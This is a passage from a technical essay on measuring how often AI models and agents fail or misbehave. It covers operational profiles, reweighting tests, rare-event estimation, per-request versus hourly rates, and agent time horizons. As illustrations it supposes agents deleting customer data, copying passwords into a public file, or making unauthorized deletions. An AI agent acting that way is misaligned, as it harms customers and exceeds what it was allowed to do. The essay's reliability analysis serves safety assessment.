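An assistant that remembers earlier conversations starts in a different state for each user, and that state changes with use. Suppose 100,000 users have each held 100 conversations without a failure. If all ten million conversations were independent trials, they would support a failure probability below 3 × 10^-7 per conversation. If a bad memory can spoil every later conversation with the same user, the independent units are the 100,000 users, and in the worst case the bound is 3 × 10^-5. The true figure depends on how strongly memories influence behavior, which the operator could measure by running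 the same requests with and without the memories.

Agents that act on their surroundings most resemble the program with the counter. A coding agent might leave behind enough temporary files after each task to fill half a percent of the disk, and delete whatever it finds when the disk is full. It would work well for about 200 tasks and then destroy a customer's data. A developer who gave it a fresh virtual machine for every test could run a million tests without seeing this failure. The tests would form a proper Bernoulli process, and the probability estimated from them would be correct for an agent that always gets a fresh machine.

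A failure probability measured on clean machines can apply in service if the operator also resets the machine before each task, as nuclear operators do with their protection system. But many agents are useful because their work stays in place, so their starting state has to count as part of the input. Testers would need copies of real working environments at many stages of use, including their clutter and half-finished changes. For an agent that runs for weeks in one environment, each trial lasts weeks, and few developers could collect even the 3,000 failure-free trials that a bound of 10^-3 requires. For such agents, Daniels and Tudor are right in practice that a failure probability from short tests on clean machines gives false confidence.

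## The input distribution behind a probability of misbehavior

Even clean, independent trials only give a probability of misbehavior for the mix of inputs in the test. With p(x) again as the probability that the model misbehaves on input x, let q(x) be the frequency of x in a stated use, as a share of all inputs. Together, the values of q(x) form the input distribution. The probability that the model misbehaves on the next input is then

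P = Σ q(x) p(x), summed over all inputs x.

The weights and sampling settings determine p(x), but q(x) depends on who uses the model and for what, so a model has a single P only for a given q.

### One model with two failure probabilities

A hypothetical assistant receives three kinds of request. Most are ordinary, some are long emotional conversations, and a very few are tasks that rely on a broken tool, such as a database that returns errors or nonsense. When a supplier changes the format of its database, tasks with broken tools rise from 0.01% to 1% of traffic, and the share of ordinary requests falls by the same amount.

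| Kind of request | Failure probability | Share before | Adds to P | Share after | Adds to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 10^-8 | 98.99% | 9.9 × 10^-9 | 98.00% | 9.8 × 10^-9 |
| Long emotional conversations | 10^-5 | 1% | 10^-7 | 1% | 10^-7 |
| Tasks with broken tools | 10^-2 | 0.01% | 10^-6 | 1% | 10^-4 |
| All requests | | 100% | 1.1 × 10^-6 | 100% | 1.0 × 10^-4 |

P becomes about 90 times higher even though the model is unchanged. At ten million requests a day, failures rise from 11 to about 1,000 a day.

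Even before the change, 90% of all failures came from the one request in 10,000 that involved a broken tool. Halving the failure probability on ordinary requests would have reduced P by less than half a percent. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have had a 90% chance of containing no task with a broken tool.

### Operational profiles

Reliability engineers call q the operational profile. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs wrote about such profiles in 1993, and Strigini and Littlewood (1997) wrote *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* to show European Space Agency suppliers how to build and use one. They define the size of a software fault as the probability that a random input from the profile triggers it, so the same fault can be large for one customer and negligible for another.

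Nobody can list the probability of every input, so Strigini and Littlewood offer three substitutes. Testers can use a mathematical formula, such as a normal distribution for the weights of parts on an assembly line. They can divide the inputs into a manageable number of classes and give each a share, as in the example above, though this doesn't specify which inputs occur within a class. Or they can specify a process that generates inputs, such as a simulator or a recording of real use. For a language model, recorded traffic is the most natural choice, because no formula describes what people type.

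Testers also get combinations of features wrong if they sample each feature separately. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of hospital records: if 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, sampling sex and pregnancy separately makes 4.5% of the test patients pregnant men. Separate sampling can also make a combination too rare. If 1% of an assistant's conversations are long and 0.01% involve a broken tool, separate sampling produces both in one conversation in a million. In real traffic the combination may be far more common, since a longer conversation has more occasions for a tool to fail.

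Musa found that developing the operational profile took more effort than any other part of statistical testing. He estimated that it takes between a person-week and a person-year, and about two person-months on average for a project with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code. But he considered even rough profiles useful for finding faults. In one telephone system, 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of use, so testing those first improved reliability quickly.

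A rough profile is much less useful for estimating a very low failure probability. Strigini and Littlewood warn that errors too small to matter for a claim of 10^-3 can undermine a claim of 10^-6. Suppose the developer in the invented example underestimates the share of tasks with broken tools by 0.01 percentage points. Correcting that error adds 10^-6 to P, nearly doubling it. The same addition would raise a failure probability of 10^-3 by only 0.1%.

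Strigini and Littlewood also point out that no definitive way exists to measure how accurate a profile is, even after real use has shown what it should have been. New software has no usage data, and people use new functions in ways the designers did not foresee. Adding a function can also change how often people use the old ones. They therefore advise writing the profile into the documents that the customer approves, to prevent later arguments about software that proved unreliable only because the customer used it differently.

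### Carrying a test result over to new traffic

When traffic changes, the developer may not have to start testing again. Suppose that no input is more than r times as frequent in use as it was in the test:

q_use(x) ≤ r × q_test(x) for every x.

Since p(x) is never negative, multiplying both sides by p(x) and adding up over all inputs gives

P_use = Σ q_use(x) p(x) ≤ r × Σ q_test(x) p(x) = r × P_test.

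In the invented example, tasks with broken tools became 100 times as frequent and no other kind of request grew, so r = 100. The new P can be at most 100 × 1.1 × 10^-6 = 1.1 × 10^-4, and its actual value is 1.0 × 10^-4. The bound is this close only because the requests that grew most are also the ones that fail most. If a kind of request that rarely fails had grown a hundredfold instead, the bound would have been the same but far above the actual value.

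If the developer has run n tests without a failure, P_test is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so P_use is below about 3r/n. With r = 100, the developer needs 300 million failure-free tests to support a bound of 10^-6 on P_use, compared with three million if r = 1.

The developer does not need to know which inputs cause failures, but the ratio has to hold for every input. In practice, an operator can measure it only for classes of input that are recognizable in the logs. Suppose that 1% of tasks with broken tools involve a database that returns another customer's records, and that the model fails on all of these tasks and no others in the class. The class then has a failure probability of 10^-2, as in the table. If these tasks grow to half of the class, its failure probability rises to 0.5 and P rises to 5 × 10^-5, about 45 times the original value. The class still makes up 0.01% of traffic,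 so an operator who tracks only that share would calculate r = 1 and miss the increase.

For inputs that the test distribution did not contain at all, the ratio is infinite and the bound is lost. All the developer can do is assume the worst, p(x) = 1. If a share s of the new traffic consists of such inputs and the ratio r holds for the rest, then

P_use ≤ r × P_test + s.

Suppose the operator adds voice input, and 0.1% of requests now arrive as imperfect transcripts, which the tests never included. The developer can no longer claim a probability of misbehavior below 10^-3 per request, however many millions of typed requests the model handled correctly. The model may handle transcripts well, but the old tests provide no statistical evidence that it does.

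Whether the bound applies depends on the distribution the testers drew from, which may include kinds of requests missing from their sample. If one in a million requests in the recorded traffic was a transcript, a sample of 10,000 would probably include none, but the ratio would still be finite and the bound would apply. If transcripts then rose to one in a thousand requests, r would be 1,000 and the bound would be very weak.

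A developer who knows the results for each class separately can do better than this bound. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the usual situation in testing AI systems, where many test cases already exist but do not follow the expected distribution. It proposes comparing each class's share of the test cases with its modelled share in use and reweighting the results accordingly.

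Suppose the developer of the invented assistant has 10,000 test cases of each kind. About 100 of the tasks with broken tools fail, and probably no other cases do. The unweighted failure rate is 100 in 30,000, or 0.33%, which is about 3,000 times the true P for the original traffic. Weighting each kind by its share of that traffic gives 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10^-6, which is nearly right. The developer would have to draw 100 million requests to get 10,000 tasks with broken tools by random sampling.

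But the reweighted estimate looks more certain than it is. Ten thousand ordinary requests without a failure only show that the failure probability for such requests is below 3 × 10^-4. Since they make up 99% of traffic, P could still be 3 × 10^-4. The developer needs both targeted tests for the dangerous classes and millions of ordinary requests.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) turns this into a rule for allocating tests. It estimates the failure probability of a class that has passed t tests without failure as 1/(t + 2), then multiplies that by the class's share of the profile. If monitoring shows a hundredfold rise in that share, the class must pass about 100 times as many tests to keep its contribution to the risk unchanged. Since that may be more tests than anyone can run, the method can also use a fixed number of tests to lower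 the risk gradually.

Protection systems such as the one at Sizewell B have the same problem, and Bishop and Povyakalo derive a conservative confidence bound for systems whose test and operational profiles differ. For ordinary programs, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) instead adjusts a worst-case bound according to how often each segment of the code runs under the new profile. In some cases it also gives a maximum failure rate that holds for any profile. It is hard to see how this method could work for a language model, which runs largely the same code for every prompt, harmless or not.

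### Driving situations and image classifiers

Developers of automated vehicles faced this problem before chatbot developers did. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) writes the acceptance criterion for such a system as a weighted sum over the inputs that satisfy stated assumptions about where and how the vehicle drives. He weights each input by its probability and requires the inputs handled safely to make up at least a set share of the total weight.

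Burton then concedes that nobody can fully know these probabilities for something as complex as automated driving. A test drive records some mix of rain, glare, roadworks and pedestrians, but the measured failure rate depends on how often the critical combinations occur, which is unknown. Any failure rate for such a system is therefore an approximation. He estimates it as the share of measured inputs on which the system fails, which treats every input as equally likely. This is reasonable only if testers choose the inputs to match the expected conditions, as he recommends. Because failures concentrate in certain situations, he doesn't think such measurements will usually be enough, and asks for further evidence about what causes the errors.

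Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to estimate the profile from data in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021). They demonstrated their method on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a neural network classifies points on a square. The points can stand for red and green traffic lights. The team divided the square into 250 × 250 cells and estimated, for each cell, the probability that the next point falls into it and the probability that the network misclassifies a point there. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cell and adding up the products gives P.

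The team estimates the profile with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every observed data point and adds the bumps together, so regions with more data points are rated more likely. The method also includes uncertainty about the profile in the uncertainty of the result, a step most test reports leave out. In the invented example, if the share of tasks with broken tools were 0.01% plus or minus 0.005%, P would be uncertain by 5 × 10^-7 even if the developer knew every p(x) exactly.

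The approach assumes that the available data are a random sample from real use. Zhao and colleagues admit that this may well be false, because developers usually balance training data by including many examples of rare categories, so that the network learns them all. Cells without data are another weak point. They contain no labelled points, so the team uses a vote among the network's own predictions to decide the correct answer, and a network that is consistently wrong in such a cell would look reliable.

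The number of cells is another obstacle. Two coordinates need 62,500 cells, and ten at the same resolution would need about 10^24. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method with scalability in mind and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They described testing with operational profiles as still at an early stage for machine learning, and knew of only two other recent studies that took the profile into account.

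### Estimating rare failures over many prompts

Research on very small values of P in language models began with toy versions of the problem. Angell and colleagues fixed the prompt and let the output vary. Wu and Hilton (2025) instead varied the input and always took the model's most likely next token, so each p(x) is 0 or 1 and P is the total frequency of the inputs that trigger the event. Their event was the appearance of one particular rare token, which stands in for misbehavior because a computer can recognize it without error.

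*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) builds on this work and describes its set-up. Wu and Hilton took three small models with one, two and four layers and defined eight input distributions. For each distribution they ran 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token ranked highest in the model's output. Other methods then had to estimate the same probabilities with a small fraction of the compute. Parulekar and Liu used 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Even the reference values are imprecise at the lower end, because an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

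One group of methods searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects the estimate for the search, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their unsafe model. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no such input and the estimate was zero, which is the most dangerous error if the token represents a catastrophe.

Another method uses the model's activations, the internal values just before the output. It splits the activations from each recorded run into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so 10,000 runs yield 100 million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

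Their own method moves towards the rare event in steps, each much more likely than the whole, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Its estimates were less biased on average but varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. If underestimates were penalized far more than overestimates, as they would be in a safety audit, the method that tends to overestimate did better. The new method also requires assuming a distribution for the activations. On one of the eight input distributions, some estimates were far too low because the assumed distribution did not fit the extremes, so choosing this distribution raises the same problem as choosing q.

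Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a similar stepwise method to full answers from ten open models and two commercial ones. They looked at two faults that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Neither fault is likely to hurt anyone, but a program can detect both reliably.

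To get a distribution that others can reproduce, the team generates prompts from random numbers. It draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, the surrogate. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. The team replaces each point with the token whose embedding is nearest, and these 40 tokens form the prompt. Because this method chooses tokens only by distance, few users would ever type the resulting prompts.

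The estimation then takes several rounds. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the team sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers, all at least 637 tokens. It varied these prompts to produce 900 more, rejecting any whose answer was shorter than 637 tokens, and again kept the top 10%, whose answers were all at least 1,267 tokens. After another round of variation, 93% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093, from 2,800 calls to the model.

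The estimates changed a great deal with the surrogate. These are the estimated probabilities of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

| Model | Model serves as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

For Nemotron Nano 9B, the two distributions give values that differ by a factor of 59, while for Mistral-7B the change is in the opposite direction. The formula that turns random numbers into points also matters. With Nemotron Nano 9B as its own surrogate, the median answer reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens, but with a simpler formula from earlier research it was 592 tokens long.

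Eshra and colleagues conclude that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured "rather than perturbing an intrinsic model-specific 'failure rate'", and that their results do not estimate how often a fault occurs in deployment. They recommend the method for comparing models on the same prompts, and their data give this some support. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning repeated itself more often than Qwen3.8-27B under both surrogates they tried, but its estimated probability was 1.2 times as high under one and seven times as high under the other. The size of the difference is therefore unknown even if the ranking is stable. The ranking could also reverse on other prompts if the two models tend to fail on different ones.

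The estimates for the two commercial models also differed, at 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the team ran them at different levels of reasoning effort. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the randomly generated prompts, another sign that they bear little resemblance to normal traffic. The team checked its method against plain sampling in four cases, and the results agreed. It does not claim that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities.

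So far, researchers have estimated very low probabilities only for input distributions they made up. Tests on realistic traffic, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation, use a more relevant q but lose precision when failures are very rare. A made-up distribution is still useful for developing methods, because everyone can sample from it and check the answer. But the frequency-ratio bound cannot extend these results to real use, because nearly everything users send is missing from the test distribution.

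### The reference-class problem

Even a developer with perfect records of all traffic would have to decide whose traffic counts. Suppose that three of the customers of the invented assistant have the following mixes:

| Customer | Requests | P |
|---|---|---|
| Translation service | All ordinary | 10^-8 |
| Companionship app | 40% long emotional conversations, the rest ordinary | 4 × 10^-6 |
| Office automation firm | 5% tasks with broken tools, the rest ordinary | 5 × 10^-4 |
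| All customers together | As in the original mix | 1.1 × 10^-6 |

The overall P is correct for the provider, but none of the three customers sees failures at that rate. The automation firm's P is 450 times as high as the average and 50,000 times as high as the translation service's. If the firm sends 0.2% of all requests, it sends every task with a broken tool and so accounts for 90% of all failures.

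Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and nothing about the case determines which class is right. A 60-year-old smoker who cycles to work has one risk of death as a 60-year-old, another as a smoker and another as a cyclist. For a model, the class can be all users, one customer, one customer's invoices, or a single prompt. Each class has its own failure rate, and none of these is the model's true rate. For a single prompt x, P becomes p(x), which is either 0 or 1 once the random seed is also fixed.

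The decision at hand usually determines which input distribution to use, so the choice is not arbitrary. Strigini and Littlewood consider one control system installed in many plants. If each failure costs money and the supplier wants to predict the total loss, the average over all plants is the right figure. If a regulator has to license one dangerous plant, the average is useless and the regulator needs an estimate for that plant. If nothing is known about a new plant, the average is the best guess, and the figure for the worst existing plant is a cautious one. Similarly, a hospital that wants to use a language model needs an estimate for its own use rather than a provider's average over millions of chats.

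They add that products like word processors may have no average user. Testers can construct an average profile, but possibly nobody uses the software that way. It would help to publish the spread between customers along with the average, and a provider with good logs could do so. However, narrower classes contain less data. A provider that has seen three million requests without failure can support a bound of 10^-6 for all customers together, but the record of a single customer who sent 3,000 of those requests supports only 10^-3.

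### Stated conditions for hardware and for models

A hardware FIT value also holds only under stated conditions. Strigini and Littlewood similarly point out that the same car has a different probability of failure with each driver, because drivers accelerate and change gear differently. Engineers deal with this by stating the conditions next to the rate, and developers of AI models could do the same.

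The reply is right in principle. A probability of misbehavior with a stated input distribution is as meaningful as a FIT value with a stated temperature. The two differ in how much work it takes to state the conditions and adjust for new ones.

The handbook methods for chips adjust a reference failure rate for a few stress factors, such as temperature, that instruments can measure at the customer's site. The failure rate varies smoothly with these factors over the normal range, so an engineer who knows it at 55°C and 85°C can estimate it at 70°C without another trial. One reference value can therefore serve thousands of customers.

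Nobody has a list of the factors that affect how often a language model misbehaves. They may include the length of the conversation, the state of the tools, and even a phrase in the system prompt that no one has thought to record. Similarity between inputs is not a reliable guide either. The paraphrases tested by Angell and colleagues showed that misbehavior rates for two wordings of the same request can differ more than those in the best and worst rows of the invented example. The set of possible inputs is also open-ended, because users keep finding new uses for a model and some deliberately look for inputs that make it fail.

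The difference shrinks when the operator controls the inputs. Burton's criterion applies only to inputs that satisfy stated assumptions, and an operator can enforce such assumptions by rejecting inputs that violate them. A model that reads invoices on one company's standard form receives inputs that vary in a few known ways, such as the supplier, the currency and the quality of the scan. The company can log all of these, calculate r when the mix changes, and keep s small by sending unfamiliar documents to a clerk. The failure probability for that use could then be checked and adjusted in much the same way as a hardware rate. A general assistant open to the public has no standard form, and its provider learns what the inputs are only as they arrive.

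## Failures per hour, per request and per task

Relays corrode and motor bearings wear while they run, so every hour of operation brings some risk of failure. A language model can misbehave only when it handles an input, so there is no risk overnight if no requests arrive. The risk over any period depends on the number and kind of requests the model receives, which makes the request a more natural unit of exposure than the hour. But safety targets are usually hourly, so applying them to a model requires converting between hourly and per-request rates.

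### Converting between requests and hours

If D requests arrive per hour and the model misbehaves on each with probability P, the expected number of failures per hour is

λ = D × P.

The figures below describe an invented model that fails on any given request with probability P = 10^-9. One running copy, or instance, handles 100 requests an hour, so it fails at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, or about once every 1,140 years. The whole service handles 2.5 billion requests a day, enough to keep about a million instances busy, and averages 2.5 failures a day.

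| Who needs the figure | Exposure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Developer comparing two models on the same inputs | One request | 10^-9 |
| Factory that runs one instance | One hour | 10^-7 |
| Person who sends 20 requests a day | One year | 7 × 10^-6 |
| Provider that has to respond to every incident | One day of the whole service | 2.5 |

A provider that published only an instance's hourly failure rate would be giving an accurate figure, but a regulator concerned with total harm would need to know about the 900 failures a year. The factory, however, has no use for the provider's daily total.

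For this instance, a value of 10^-9 per request is a hundred times weaker than the aviation limit of 10^-9 per flight hour. To match that limit, P would have to be 10^-11. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 300 billion requests without a failure, which is 120 days of the service's entire traffic.

The conversion requires P to be an average over requests, not over hours. Suppose an instance receives 190 requests an hour during the day, with a failure probability of 10^-9 each, and 10 an hour at night from automated jobs, with a failure probability of 10^-7 each. It averages 100 requests an hour and 6 × 10^-7 failures an hour. Averaging the two probabilities without weighting them by traffic would give 5 × 10^-6 failures an hour, more than eight times too many. P must also stay the same when D changes, which it would not if the operator diverted requests to a smaller, less reliable model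 whenever the servers were full.

The expected number of failures does not depend on whether they are independent, but most conclusions that people draw from it do. If failures are independent and average 2.5 a day, about 8% of days have none. If they come in bursts of 25 with the same average, about 90% of days have none and the rest have at least 25.

Even when the conversion is valid, the hourly rate depends on the workload as much as on the model. If a faster chip lets the instance handle 1,000 requests an hour instead of 100, its hourly failure rate rises tenfold, although each answer is as safe as before. A claim about the hourly failure rate therefore has to state the request rate.

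### Hourly targets for learned components

Engineers who want to put a neural network into a car or an aircraft face the conversion in the opposite direction. They have an hourly limit and need to know how often the network may be wrong. An early proposal came from Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, who borrowed a formula from a technical specification for safety sensors:

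P_safe > 1 − L/D.

Here P_safe is the probability that an output lies within the safe range, L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of requests per hour. The formula is the conversion above, solved for the error probability. For SIL 3, the second-strictest level of IEC 61508, the paper uses a required P_safe of 1 − 2.5 × 10^-8, from the specification's table.

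SIL 3 allows at most 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour. Dividing this limit by the number of requests per hour gives the allowed error probability per request, which is 2.5 × 10^-8 for a system that handles four requests an hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second makes 36,000 requests an hour, so its allowed error probability would be only about 3 × 10^-12 per picture.

The paper's example is a network that estimates the distance to an object, with errors that follow a normal distribution. For all but 2.5 × 10^-8 of the errors (one in 40 million) to fall within the safe range, the range has to extend 5.6 standard deviations to either side. A developer with a few thousand measurements would therefore be relying on the assumed shape of the distribution rather than on data. Morikawa and Matsubara rated the method among the cheapest of their five approaches, but they noted the lack of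 experience with it and wanted each industry to discuss whether it applies.

The formula also counts every wrong output as a separate dangerous failure, which poorly describes a camera that photographs the same object many times. One wrong picture among many good ones may do no harm, and a long run of wrong pictures is a single accident.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, dealt with this by starting from the accident and working down to the individual image. His example is a warning system for taxiing aircraft, in which a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in a video feed. Losing the warning is a minor failure, because pilots also watch for the signs, and the limit is 10^-3 per flight hour. An earlier study had allotted 4 × 10^-4 per flight to signs that the network misses, then halved this to 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation, assuming two signs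 and four hours per flight.

The network sees 12 pictures of a sign in the time available, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more pictures. If each picture fails independently with probability m, the probability of missing the sign is

sum of C(12, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(12 − i), for i = 7 to 12,

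where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. At m = 0.1 this comes to 5 × 10^-5, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit at m = 0.124. So Pai requires the network to miss a sign in at most 10% of pictures, which is an easy target to test. He calculates that about 26,400 independent pictures are enough to estimate m to within 0.012, with at most one chance in 1,000 of a larger error.

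The ease comes from assuming that misses are independent, which Pai admits is false. The 12 pictures show the same sign from nearly the same angle, taken in just over a second. Suppose glare hides one sign in 1,000 throughout the approach, and the network otherwise misses 9.9% of pictures at random. The network still meets the 10% requirement per picture, but the system misses about one sign in 950, five times the limit.

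Pai defends his use of the binomial formula by saying that it only sets the requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic, correlated pictures. This is reasonable as long as they also verify the requirement per taxi operation, since meeting the requirement per picture does not guarantee it. By the 3/n rule, verifying a limit of 2 × 10^-4 takes 15,000 simulated or real approaches without a missed sign.

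The derivation also assumes that the camera works, that nothing corrupts the data on the way, that no other object resembles the sign, and that the mix of scenes stays the same for as long as the claim is in use. Pai leaves out false alarms and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### The half-life of an agent

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a single request, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program. Counting this as one request, the same as a question about the weather, leaves out most of its chances to fail. A failure rate per unit of task length would be more useful if failures accumulated evenly over the task.

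In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that there is, using data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests agents on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and METR (2026) stresses that agents are usually much faster than people when they succeed.

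In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each human-minute of the task, provided it has not failed already. This is the constant failure rate of hardware with human-minutes in place of hours. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it.

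Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which the agent must complete, and that it rarely recovers from a mistake. METR had estimated time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Ord thought the ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the 0.32 expected under a constant failure rate, given the noise in the data. His curve also fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He claimed only that a constant rate was roughly right for these tasks, and left open whether it held for others.

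Other models fitted a constant failure rate less well. Such a rate predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

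A natural reading is that the failure rate falls as the task goes on, because a model with a low ratio does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant rate predicts. Hamilton (2026) reached this conclusion by fitting Weibull curves,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is lower and rises if it is higher. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this in February 2026 and gave up the constant rate. He was puzzled, though, that κ for Opus 4.5 was no lower than for other agents, since a low κ would have explained its unusual ratio.

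### What the ratio of two horizons can show

METR does not measure the two horizons separately. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits one curve per agent across all tasks and reads both values off that curve. With h again as the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success declines. Success is 80% when (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the ratio of the horizons is (1/4)^(1/β) and depends on nothing but β. The ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5 means that β was about 0.58. It contains no separate information about tasks that the model solves 80% of the time.

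A few failures on very easy tasks can greatly flatten this curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% and 80% horizons would be 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to what Ord's model predicts. Even with METR's own curve, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

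A bigger problem is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) estimates how much their difficulty varies. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Such differences alone can produce a low ratio. Suppose that at every task length, the agent has a half-life of 20 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. The failure rate is constant within each task, but across all tasks the agent succeeds 80% of the time at 28 minutes and 50% of the time at 5 hours 17 minutes. The ratio is 0.09, as for Opus 4.5. The failure rate appears to decline for the same reason that the failure rate of chips drops early on, which is that the weak units fail and leave the sound ones.

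Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of METR's form with a ratio of 1/4 or less could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks in which the rate rises as the agent works. No amount of additional data of the same kind would distinguish the two cases. The Weibull fits have the same weakness.

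Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, one run succeeds with probability exp(−λt). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2λt), the same as one run of a task twice as long. This equality still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that their mix is the same at every length. In the invented mixture, two runs of a task of 5 hours 17 minutes both succeed 42% of the time, and so does one run of a task of 10 hours 34 minutes. The single task with the same success probability as two runs would be more than twice as long if the failure rate fell during a task, and less than twice as long if it rose.

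Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly indicated a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the data pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models, including Opus 4.5. In the newer release, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but the result held for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed. For the other tasks, METR estimates how long a person would take.

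The test also assumes that separate runs are independent given the task, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Zhao points out that difficulty for the agent may grow faster than the time a human needs, while the failure rate during the work stays the same.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily on either side of that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the length by ten. A fixed failure rate per human-minute can't be right for an agent if some minutes add so much more difficulty than others.

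The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, while the data don't clearly favor either curve. METR considers 99% horizons impossible to estimate with its present tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### From failed tasks to misbehavior

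METR records whether an agent completed its task. An agent that gives up, or delivers a program that doesn't work, has failed but has not misbehaved. Another agent may copy a customer's passwords into a public file and then deliver a working program, which METR counts as a success when it calculates the time horizon. We therefore couldn't calculate a rate of misbehavior from the half-life, even if the half-life were perfectly established.

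The survival model also fits misbehavior less well. Ord's model treats a failure as final, since one failed subtask ruins the whole task, but an agent that deletes one file without permission can carry on and delete another. A developer therefore has to decide whether to count incidents or tasks with at least one incident. If 1% of tasks contain ten unauthorized deletions each and the rest contain none, there are 0.1 incidents per task, which is ten times the rate of affected tasks.

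The risk probably doesn't accumulate evenly over time either. Many kinds of harm are possible only at certain steps, such as when the agent holds a password or runs an irreversible command. Suppose an agent misuses an irreversible command with probability 10^-6 each time it runs one. A server clean-up that takes a person four hours might contain 40 of these commands, which gives 4 × 10^-5 expected incidents. A four-hour literature review might contain none. For this harm, irreversible commands would be a better unit of exposure than hours, and a developer can count them in the logs. The same unit would be useless for measuring the risk that an agent writes a misleading report.

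Anyone who quotes an hourly rate for an agent has to specify whether the hours are the agent's running time or the time a person would need for the same work. If the clean-up would take a person four hours and the agent finishes it in 20 minutes, 4 × 10^-5 incidents per task is 10^-5 per human-hour but 1.2 × 10^-4 per hour of running time. Faster chips would raise the running-time rate further without making the clean-up any more dangerous.

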